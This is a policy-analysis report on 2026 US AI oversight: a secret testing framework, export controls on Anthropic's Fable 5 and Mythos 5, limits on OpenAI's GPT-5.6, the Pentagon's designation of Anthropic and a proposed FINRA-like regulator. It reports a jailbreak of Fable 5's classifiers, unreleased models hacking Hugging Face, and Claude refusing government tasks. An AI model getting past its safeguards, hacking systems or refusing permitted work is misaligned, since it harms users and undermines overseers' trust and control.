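On Monday 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official's statement did not mention the benchmark, so whether the tests were also ready is unclear from it.

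White House staff went over the framework with companies the next day. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions as saying that only companies in the process would receive the details. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official had said on Monday that the White House would not necessarily share something widely just because it was unclassified.

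The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as still unpublished on 13 October and listed some basic facts outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and whether a participating company may share its model with foreign governments.

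Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from leaks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites reports that the framework covers models that are closed, state of the art and a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". "National-security risk" also seems broader than the order's definition, which mentions only cyber capabilities.

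Officials reportedly told companies to submit models that were nearly ready to launch, not early versions. The government learns more about what people will actually use by testing a nearly finished model. But the developer then hears about any serious problem just before launch, when changes are harder to make and the pressure to go ahead is greatest.

During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees would have limited access to the model. Nolan thinks this could restrict how companies use their own unreleased models. If so, taking part could be a considerable burden for a developer, especially one that uses its newest model to write software. The restriction would also address a real danger, because unreleased models hacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI.

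The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, although the order makes no such exception. The strongest Chinese models are mostly open-weight, and their developers would be unlikely to join an American program anyway. Leaving out American open-weight models is harder to defend, because early testing matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. If someone finds a dangerous capability after release, a company can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall copies of an open-weight one. Some open-weight developers do not want the exemption, because customers may prefer models that seem to have government approval.

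It is also unclear who has joined. Nolan reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Forlini could not tell that day whether the framework was final. Between them, Nolan and Forlini listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia as attending. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, names the same six as taking part in the process. No signed agreement has been published, and a company can attend a briefing or approve of a plan without promising to submit its next model.

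### The case for secrecy and its costs

The government has good reason to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a detailed description of what the NSA considers dangerous could help attackers. These reasons do not justify secrecy about basic rules such as who may join, how long a review takes and how a company can dispute the result.

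De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export controls have combined public and secret parts for decades. The government publishes limits, such as encryption key length or chip performance, so that companies can tell whether a rule applies to them, but keeps its assessment methods classified. She suggests a similar public screen for AI models, based on computing power or capability.

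The comparison is useful but imperfect, because anyone can measure a key's length, while officials and developers may disagree about how well a model hacks. Developers could still use a public screening test to decide when they should ask the NSA about a model. At present, a small company outside the briefings would have to guess.

Secrecy also makes it harder to judge whether the order works. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. The public therefore lost one source of government test results, with no replacement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling", Forlini reported.

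### Cooperation and refusal

The administration argues that it gets more from developers by working with them than by giving them orders. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contrasts this approach with Biden's "top-down" rules. Developers know their models best, and a company that cooperates willingly may send engineers to explain a strange result, while a company under compulsion might send only what its lawyers advise. A voluntary system is also quick to set up because Congress does not have to pass anything, and officials can change the tests as models improve.

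Some evidence supports this view. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes a regulatory "choke point", noted before the signing that OpenAI and Anthropic had offered their models for testing since 2024. Forlini reports that Google said on 21 July, more than a week before the framework was due, that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the benefits of a voluntary review outweighed its drawbacks even when the limit was 90 days. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already decided to cooperate, so their actions are little evidence of how a reluctant company would behave.

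If a developer declines, the order gives officials no way to compel it. The NSA's director could not test the model until the developer released it, when criminals could be using it too. The government might not know that the model was dangerous, because nobody has to report a training run or a worrying test result. The public would not know that the developer had declined. Lennett reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, said the order was voluntary and "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

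Sanders went too far, since the directive to federal agencies is mandatory and the clearinghouse may do some good without every developer's help. But he had a point about early access. A voluntary system can work well while a few companies build all the most dangerous models and all of them want good relations with Washington, but it becomes less useful as more companies catch up.

Other critics share Sacks's worry from May that companies cannot really refuse. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan's readers to expect a "de facto licensing regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes a similar argument. Tom's Hardware reported that Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute fears officials could use their say over trusted partners against companies that quarrel with the administration.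 Frazier and Rozenshtein add that organizations left off the list of trusted partners may be less prepared for new attacks.

By 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) was claiming that events had proved the order to be an involuntary licensing system. It cited restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models that officials had imposed or requested that month. These show that officials were willing to pressure developers, but the framework did not exist yet, and the order had given officials no new power over the companies. Officials used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models ten days after the signing.

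## Restrictions placed on single companies

In March 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company insisted on two limits to military use of its models. On 2 June, Trump signed an order disclaiming any mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to let foreigners use its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for all its customers that evening. Later that month, officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed, although no law required it to. Officials took all three actions without relying on a new statute or executive order.

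### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 letters

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as one underlying model with different safeguards. It offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous hacking requests. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Government testers had examined Fable 5 before the release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

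Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, or a way around the safeguards, for Fable 5. After the government learned of their report, officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the models, one of them told Axios, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, Anthropic had to get an individual license, until further notice, before sending either model abroad or giving it to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

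The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees but not Americans in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, as Anthropic told customers that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Two days later, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. On 15 June, Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive.

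On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic give Mythos 5, without a license, to its own foreign employees and to organizations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the approved customers as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

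Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement that the decision followed the Bureau of Industry and Security's evaluation of the risk that someone would divert the models.

Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

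Anthropic published a longer list of promises. It would give government partners early access to important new models and their safeguards, with help from its staff. It would also tell officials about significant jailbreaks, take part in Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, and provide computing power for government research. Anthropic was already doing some of this. Still, Lutnick obtained commitments about future models from the company while one of its products was offline, whereas under the June order the government could only invite developers to cooperate.

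### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The administration and Anthropic gave very different accounts of the problem. David Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Lutnick's formal reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. His letter did not explain how these services would get the models or what they would do with them.

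Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

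Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it tested, so other researchers could check much of its claim. If it was right, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese intelligence officers would have achieved little in this case, because a Chinese model could already do what the researchers had shown. But the comparison covers only the results in Amazon's report, and officials may have worried that someone else would do more with the same technique.

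The government has said less about its evidence. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, faced questions about the letter at a House hearing in July. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks. He pointed to CAISI as the place where the department assesses models.

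According to Anthropic, however, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap. Without the evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether officials found such a gap or acted on an alarming report before anyone had checked it properly.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Théodore Christakis, a law professor, allows that the controls may have reflected a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response (*The Anthropic episode*). The classifier is some evidence that the concern was real, but Anthropic could have added it without first taking both models away from everyone.

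### How using a model became an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian products and technology that also have military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security does so through the Export Administration Regulations. Companies usually check a public list to see whether they need a license. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead wrote privately to one company, as the department had done with Nvidia in 2022. The department can send this kind of letter, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, without proposing a rule or taking public comment.

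The bureau has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters usually concerned particular products and buyers, while Lutnick's covered every foreigner.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited:

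- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a license because there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, which is part of the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

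Export law can also apply to people who never leave the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If a San Francisco laboratory gives controlled technology to an Indian engineer on a work visa, for example, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents of the United States.

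This explains how Commerce could try to restrict Anthropic's foreign staff. A model's weights are close to what export lawyers normally mean by technology. Ordinary customers never receive the weights. They send requests over the internet and get answers from a model that stays on servers owned by Anthropic or a cloud company.

It is doubtful whether that answer counts as a "release" of the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not treat remote use of software as an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked that power.

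Commerce could have replied that access to a model might still give away some of its technology. A foreign developer can send the model a huge number of questions and use the answers to train a competing model, a process called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts that this argument would succeed. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but excludes object code, the version that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the source.

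Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that a model's answer could itself be an export if it helped someone build a controlled hacking tool. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some hacking tools. This theory fits the danger better than treating every chat with Fable 5 as an export. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not name any controlled item that their answers might help someone make.

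The letter's worldwide reach is also hard to reconcile with section 744.22, which concerns military intelligence in specific countries. The letter required a license for every foreigner, whatever their country or use of the models. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports about the models gave Commerce a factual basis for fearing foreign military use, but says there is no precedent for imposing such a broad requirement on that basis.

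Sanctions law would not have been easier to use. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is already the legal basis for limits on some cloud services to Russia, but it exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. It also has no direct equivalent of the private letter.

Before the letter was public, Rozenshtein considered the legal framework "facially plausible". The *Harvard Law Review* essay, written after Bloomberg published the letter, calls the legal backing novel and uncertain. The case for controlling the weights and the staff who handle them seems fairly good, but the case seems weak for controlling every customer's use, the restriction that took Fable 5 off the market.

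### Why the June order did not get in the way

Section 3(c) of the June order banned mandatory licensing but did not affect powers under other laws, including the 2018 Act, on which Lutnick relied. Trump could have told Commerce not to use its export powers against AI models, but his order did not do so.

Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticizes the administration for disclaiming licensing and then, within ten days, using the fastest and least accountable power it had. Kessler described the June order and that power as parts of one system, telling the House that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the order. A developer that heard this would have good reason to hesitate before declining a voluntary review.

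### The request to OpenAI

A source told Axios that OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic took down its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Lutnick about the model on 24 June. The next day, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that officials wanted a smaller launch.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office, according to Quartz (2026). Altman told employees that OpenAI would start with 20 partners and that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI began this limited preview on 26 June. Cybersecurity Dive stressed that the company was complying with a request, not a legally binding order. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI also described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

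Altman nonetheless objected to the arrangement. He wrote in the memo that it was "not our preferred long term model" and on X that the process was not quite what OpenAI considered optimal. In its public statement, OpenAI called the preview a "short-term step" and said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. When Axios reported that the administration had given a green light, a White House official objected to the description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the June order's ban on licensing.

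That was legally correct, because Commerce had not sent OpenAI the kind of letter it sent Anthropic. But it was less convincing as a description of what had happened, because an official who approves customers one at a time does much of what a licensing agency does. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two models after reportedly refusing to pause them.

The arrangement was still much less harmful to OpenAI than the letter was to Anthropic. OpenAI delayed a launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that people were already using for their work. Officials could also learn about GPT-5.6 before the public had it, which was a better time to intervene if they were going to intervene at all. The main fault of the arrangement was that it had no written criteria or time limit.

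### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began with a $200 million contract that the company signed in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon later sought permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the talks failed.

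Because of this dispute, Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. In March the government did so under two statutes, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Such a designation can keep a supplier's products out of the department's systems and out of contractors' work for the department, but it does not stop the supplier from selling to anyone else.

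Each statute led to a separate lawsuit, with opposite results.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Part of the law on the military | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
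| Result | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation stays in force |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had misused section 3252 and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. Her case also covered the administration's broader restrictions on the company, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

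The D.C. Circuit saw the conflict mainly as a dispute over reliability. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk. Claude had refused some tasks that government users requested. An Anthropic executive had also raised concerns about Claude's use in an overseas military mission, which alarmed the Pentagon and the contractor that supplied the software. Because Anthropic could train its restrictions into the model, Katsas found it reasonable to worry that a critical defense system might "fail to engage".

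Katsas rejected the retaliation claim too. In his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential, not for its opinions. He also held that the department had given Anthropic prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress passed FASCSA to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that an American company openly building limits into its product was a different matter. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

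The majority's worry about reliability is reasonable, because an army cannot depend on a tool whose maker may stop it from working during an operation. But the Pentagon could have addressed most of that worry by ending the contract and buying another model. The designation also stopped contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, and the evidence for going that far was weaker. HSF Kramer notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after deployment, and that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

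News reports were sometimes unclear about whether the restrictions still applied. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* suggested that Lin's injunction kept the ban lifted, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explained that the FASCSA restrictions remained in force despite the California ruling. Winning in California therefore gave Anthropic little practical protection in defense work.

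On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same panel or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

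The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to base a prediction on. The government claims that little is at stake, but this is hard to accept because the ruling could apply to any American supplier whose product has limits that the Pentagon dislikes. CCIA, a technology industry association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this leaves contractors uncertain.

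### Speed, reasons and equal treatment

Commerce acted three days after Anthropic released Fable 5. If the model had been as dangerous as Sacks claimed, waiting months for a new regulation would have been foolish, and agencies were not due to finish the voluntary framework until August. Commerce could send the letter quickly partly because few offices had to approve it. Kessler told the House that "is informed" letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications.

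But those reviews can catch mistakes, and this letter seems to have contained some. Amazon's report concerned the safeguards on Fable 5, yet Lutnick also cut off Mythos 5, which a few trusted organizations were using to defend their systems. Axios reported that the loss hurt American allies' cyber capabilities. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

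Export law also restricts access by nationality, which has little to do with whether someone intends to commit a crime. Everyone lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality. If it had been able to, an American criminal could have kept using the model while a British security researcher lost access.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues for proportionate remedies. Commerce could, for example, have given Anthropic a few days to block the reported technique and threatened to restrict the model if the company failed. Sacks's account suggests that officials tried something like this and that Anthropic refused. Nobody has published the exchange, so it's hard to know how much time officials offered or exactly what they asked for.

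On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic and whether they had given it a chance to fix the problem. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the 2018 Act requires before the department treats something as an emerging technology. Kessler's later remarks about "is informed" letters do not fully answer this last question, because Lutnick had also relied on the separate power over emerging technologies.

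The same members asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard. The question matters because Anthropic said that competing models could do what alarmed officials, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them. Hegseth made the letter look more like part of a feud by celebrating it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out of its building "forever". Lin's later finding of retaliation makes the suspicion of a feud more reasonable, although it concerned the Pentagon's conduct and does not show why Commerce acted.

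Officials may also have had no improper motive and simply treated a cooperative company better than a stubborn one. OpenAI showed them its model before launch and accepted their request, while Anthropic, by the administration's account, did not take their concerns seriously. The complaint came from one of Anthropic's investors, which would have had little reason to damage the company. Favoring a cooperative company is understandable, but it makes a company's treatment depend partly on how well its managers get on with the people in office.

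A private letter is also difficult to challenge. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion LegalTech sued, which left the court little time to rule. The legal questions therefore remain open, and Lutnick kept the power to start another dispute. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, objected that the administration increasingly makes major policy through letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

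Commerce could make its approach more predictable even without a new statute. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau publish technical thresholds for worrying models, using the control-list category for new items it has not yet classified. Developers would then know when to expect a license requirement. The bureau would still need to settle whether remote use of a model is an export, a question Congress could address by passing the House's bill.

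Anthropic did not object to government control in principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay published days before the letter arrived that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, with protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein, too, wants Congress to set standards and a defined process if the government is going to decide when models can be available. The administration instead worked for part of the summer on another executive order, which would have given developers a more predictable reviewer that they paid for.

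## The stalled order for an industry-funded regulator

In August 2026, The Information reported that a draft executive order to create an AI regulator had circulated inside the administration and then stalled. The draft called for a self-regulatory organization, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. The best-known example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. As far as the public record shows, Trump never signed the order. The White House has not published the draft, so outsiders know little beyond its aim.

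### The Hassabis plan

The proposal drew wide attention on 14 July, when *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for an American standards body modelled on FINRA. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would pay most of the cost, because testing large models requires a lot of computing power and expensive specialists.

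The body would set benchmarks and update them regularly. Any organization whose model exceeded the thresholds would count as a "Frontier Lab", and would at first share new models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rules could cover foreign and open-weight models, but would exempt models below the frontier, including most from startups and universities.

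This proposal went well beyond the June order. The tests would cover biological threats and signs of deception as well as hacking, and the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis said he was hearing "very positive" noises from the administration and wanted the body working by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

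Other executives welcomed the plan. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, names Microsoft's Satya Nadella as a supporter and quotes Elon Musk calling the plan "certainly a good starting point for discussions". Even David Sacks, who had stopped the May order, thought the idea had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted something stricter, a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release.

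### Bessent's proposal

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan inside the administration. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of that report, cites unnamed people who said the new regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as FINRA does. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, and Trump had not yet seen it.

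The plan was partly a response to developers' complaints about the export restriction on Anthropic and the request to OpenAI in June. It was also meant to reassure Wall Street firms worried about AI-assisted hacking. The AI and financial industries would both have had a larger role in setting safety standards. Officials sped up their work after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American ones and set off a fall in AI-related shares.

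Bloomberg's sources left open which tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do. The SEC has long experience of supervising self-regulatory bodies, but Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, notes that it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge a model's hacking or biological capabilities. Thomas, who had proposed a FINRA for AI in April, would instead build the supervising agency out of CAISI. But CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had just resigned after about three months.

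### Who objected

The fullest account of the objections is a Wall Street Journal report from mid-September, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Its unnamed sources said that Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had each told Trump of their concerns about who would be chosen for the body and whether it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also preferred the administration's existing light-touch approach. Trump did not agree to set up the body, which frustrated some of his staff.

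Musk had praised the plan only as a starting point, so his position is less contradictory than it looks. He and Zuckerberg also had fair reason to be suspicious, because the head of a rival laboratory was promoting the plan in Washington and their own companies might have had to submit models to the resulting body. But their objection was to who would sit on the board, and the drafters could have met it by changing how members were chosen. Nobody has reported whether they offered to.

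Huang's company, Nvidia, sells chips to developers and had other disputes with the White House over AI models. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reported in late August that officials were considering a ban on Chinese open models despite protests from Nvidia and others.

Officials complained to AI companies that they could not build a consensus while chief executives kept contacting Trump directly. But the administration may also have had doubts of its own. In September, Vice President JD Vance said he felt "a little bit weird" about companies begging the government to regulate them, and compared their requests to a Trojan horse.

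No public report since then shows the White House reviving the draft. In September it turned to a voluntary accord with six companies. Tam, in *United States*, describes the federal approach as still largely voluntary and notes that several bipartisan bills for mandatory safeguards have not become law. The idea could return through Trump's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the group must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, Senator Mark Warner complained that nobody yet knew whether the group's leader, Jay Clayton, would set safety standards or review models in his new role.

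### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit organization funded by its members' fees (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). A firm that wants to trade securities for the American public must register with the SEC and, with narrow exceptions, join FINRA. A firm that resigned to avoid FINRA's rules would have to stop doing most of its business.

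FINRA generally files proposed new rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and approves or rejects them. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative. FINRA's staff examine member firms and bring charges against those they think have broken the rules. A hearing panel can then fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

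All of this rests on the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which Congress amended in 1938 to let associations of brokers register with the SEC and discipline their members. FINRA's predecessor registered the following year. Brokers could still stay out, though at a commercial disadvantage. Congress strengthened the SEC's control over the associations' rules in 1975 but waited until 1983 to make membership compulsory for nearly all firms dealing with the public.

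FINRA therefore began with voluntary membership, as Hassabis proposed for AI. But making membership compulsory took 45 years and another act of Congress. Hassabis wrote that compulsory membership "could quickly follow" for frontier models once the tests worked.

### What an order could copy

The table compares FINRA's main powers with what a president could do for AI without a new statute.

| FINRA's power | Basis in the Exchange Act | What an order could do for AI |
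|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | Section 15(b)(8) | Invite developers to join, or favor members in federal contracts |
| Binding rules, subject to SEC approval | Section 19(b) | Tell an agency to review and endorse voluntary standards |
| Fines, suspension and expulsion | Section 15A(b)(7) | Encourage members to accept penalties by contract |
| Membership fees | Section 15A(b)(5) | Ask developers to contribute |
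| SEC supervision | Sections 15A and 19 | Assign an agency to advise the body, within that agency's existing powers |

An order could therefore set up a body like FINRA, but a developer could refuse to join, or could leave after an unwelcome test result. Penalties in a contract might discourage members from breaking the rules, but might also discourage companies from signing.

The SEC's part would be especially hard to copy. The Exchange Act lets the SEC register associations of brokers and dealers, and a president cannot extend that authority to AI developers by order. Thomas points to self-regulatory bodies in futures trading, electricity and horse racing that answer to other agencies, so Kahn seems to be wrong that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to such bodies. But Congress legislated for each of those industries, and it has passed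 no such law for AI.

Thomas agrees that the full version needs a statute, but suggests that a president could start without one. Under the Defense Production Act, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that protects them from antitrust liability. They might need that protection because competitors who jointly decide when to release products can look like a cartel, especially if they agree to slow down. One of the Act's conditions is that the attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive agreement, or no agreement, could not reasonably achieve the same purpose.

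The group could then write testing guidelines and send them to CAISI for approval, and agencies would be allowed to buy AI only from companies that followed them. This would put pressure on developers that want government business, but much less on a company that sells mainly to consumers, or one that publishes its weights and does not seek federal contracts. Courts have also limited how far a president can use contracts to regulate companies. For example, judges blocked Biden's vaccination requirement for contractors' staff.

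Officials also had a less formal way to fill the gap. Commerce had just restricted a single company's models, Anthropic's, by letter, and other developers might have joined a voluntary body to avoid the same treatment. That might have made the body effective, but membership would then have depended on the kind of unpredictable pressure the plan was supposed to replace.

### The constitutional challenge to FINRA

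Even with a statute, an AI regulator of this kind would face a constitutional problem. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let a private body help regulate an industry only if a government agency keeps control. Opponents of FINRA argue that the SEC's control of it is too weak.

The leading case began when FINRA tried to expel a brokerage called Alpine Securities through an expedited proceeding. In November 2024, the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court blocked the expulsion until the SEC had a chance to act, but let FINRA's proceeding continue. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, so the ruling stood and the broader challenge to FINRA's powers went back to the trial court unresolved.

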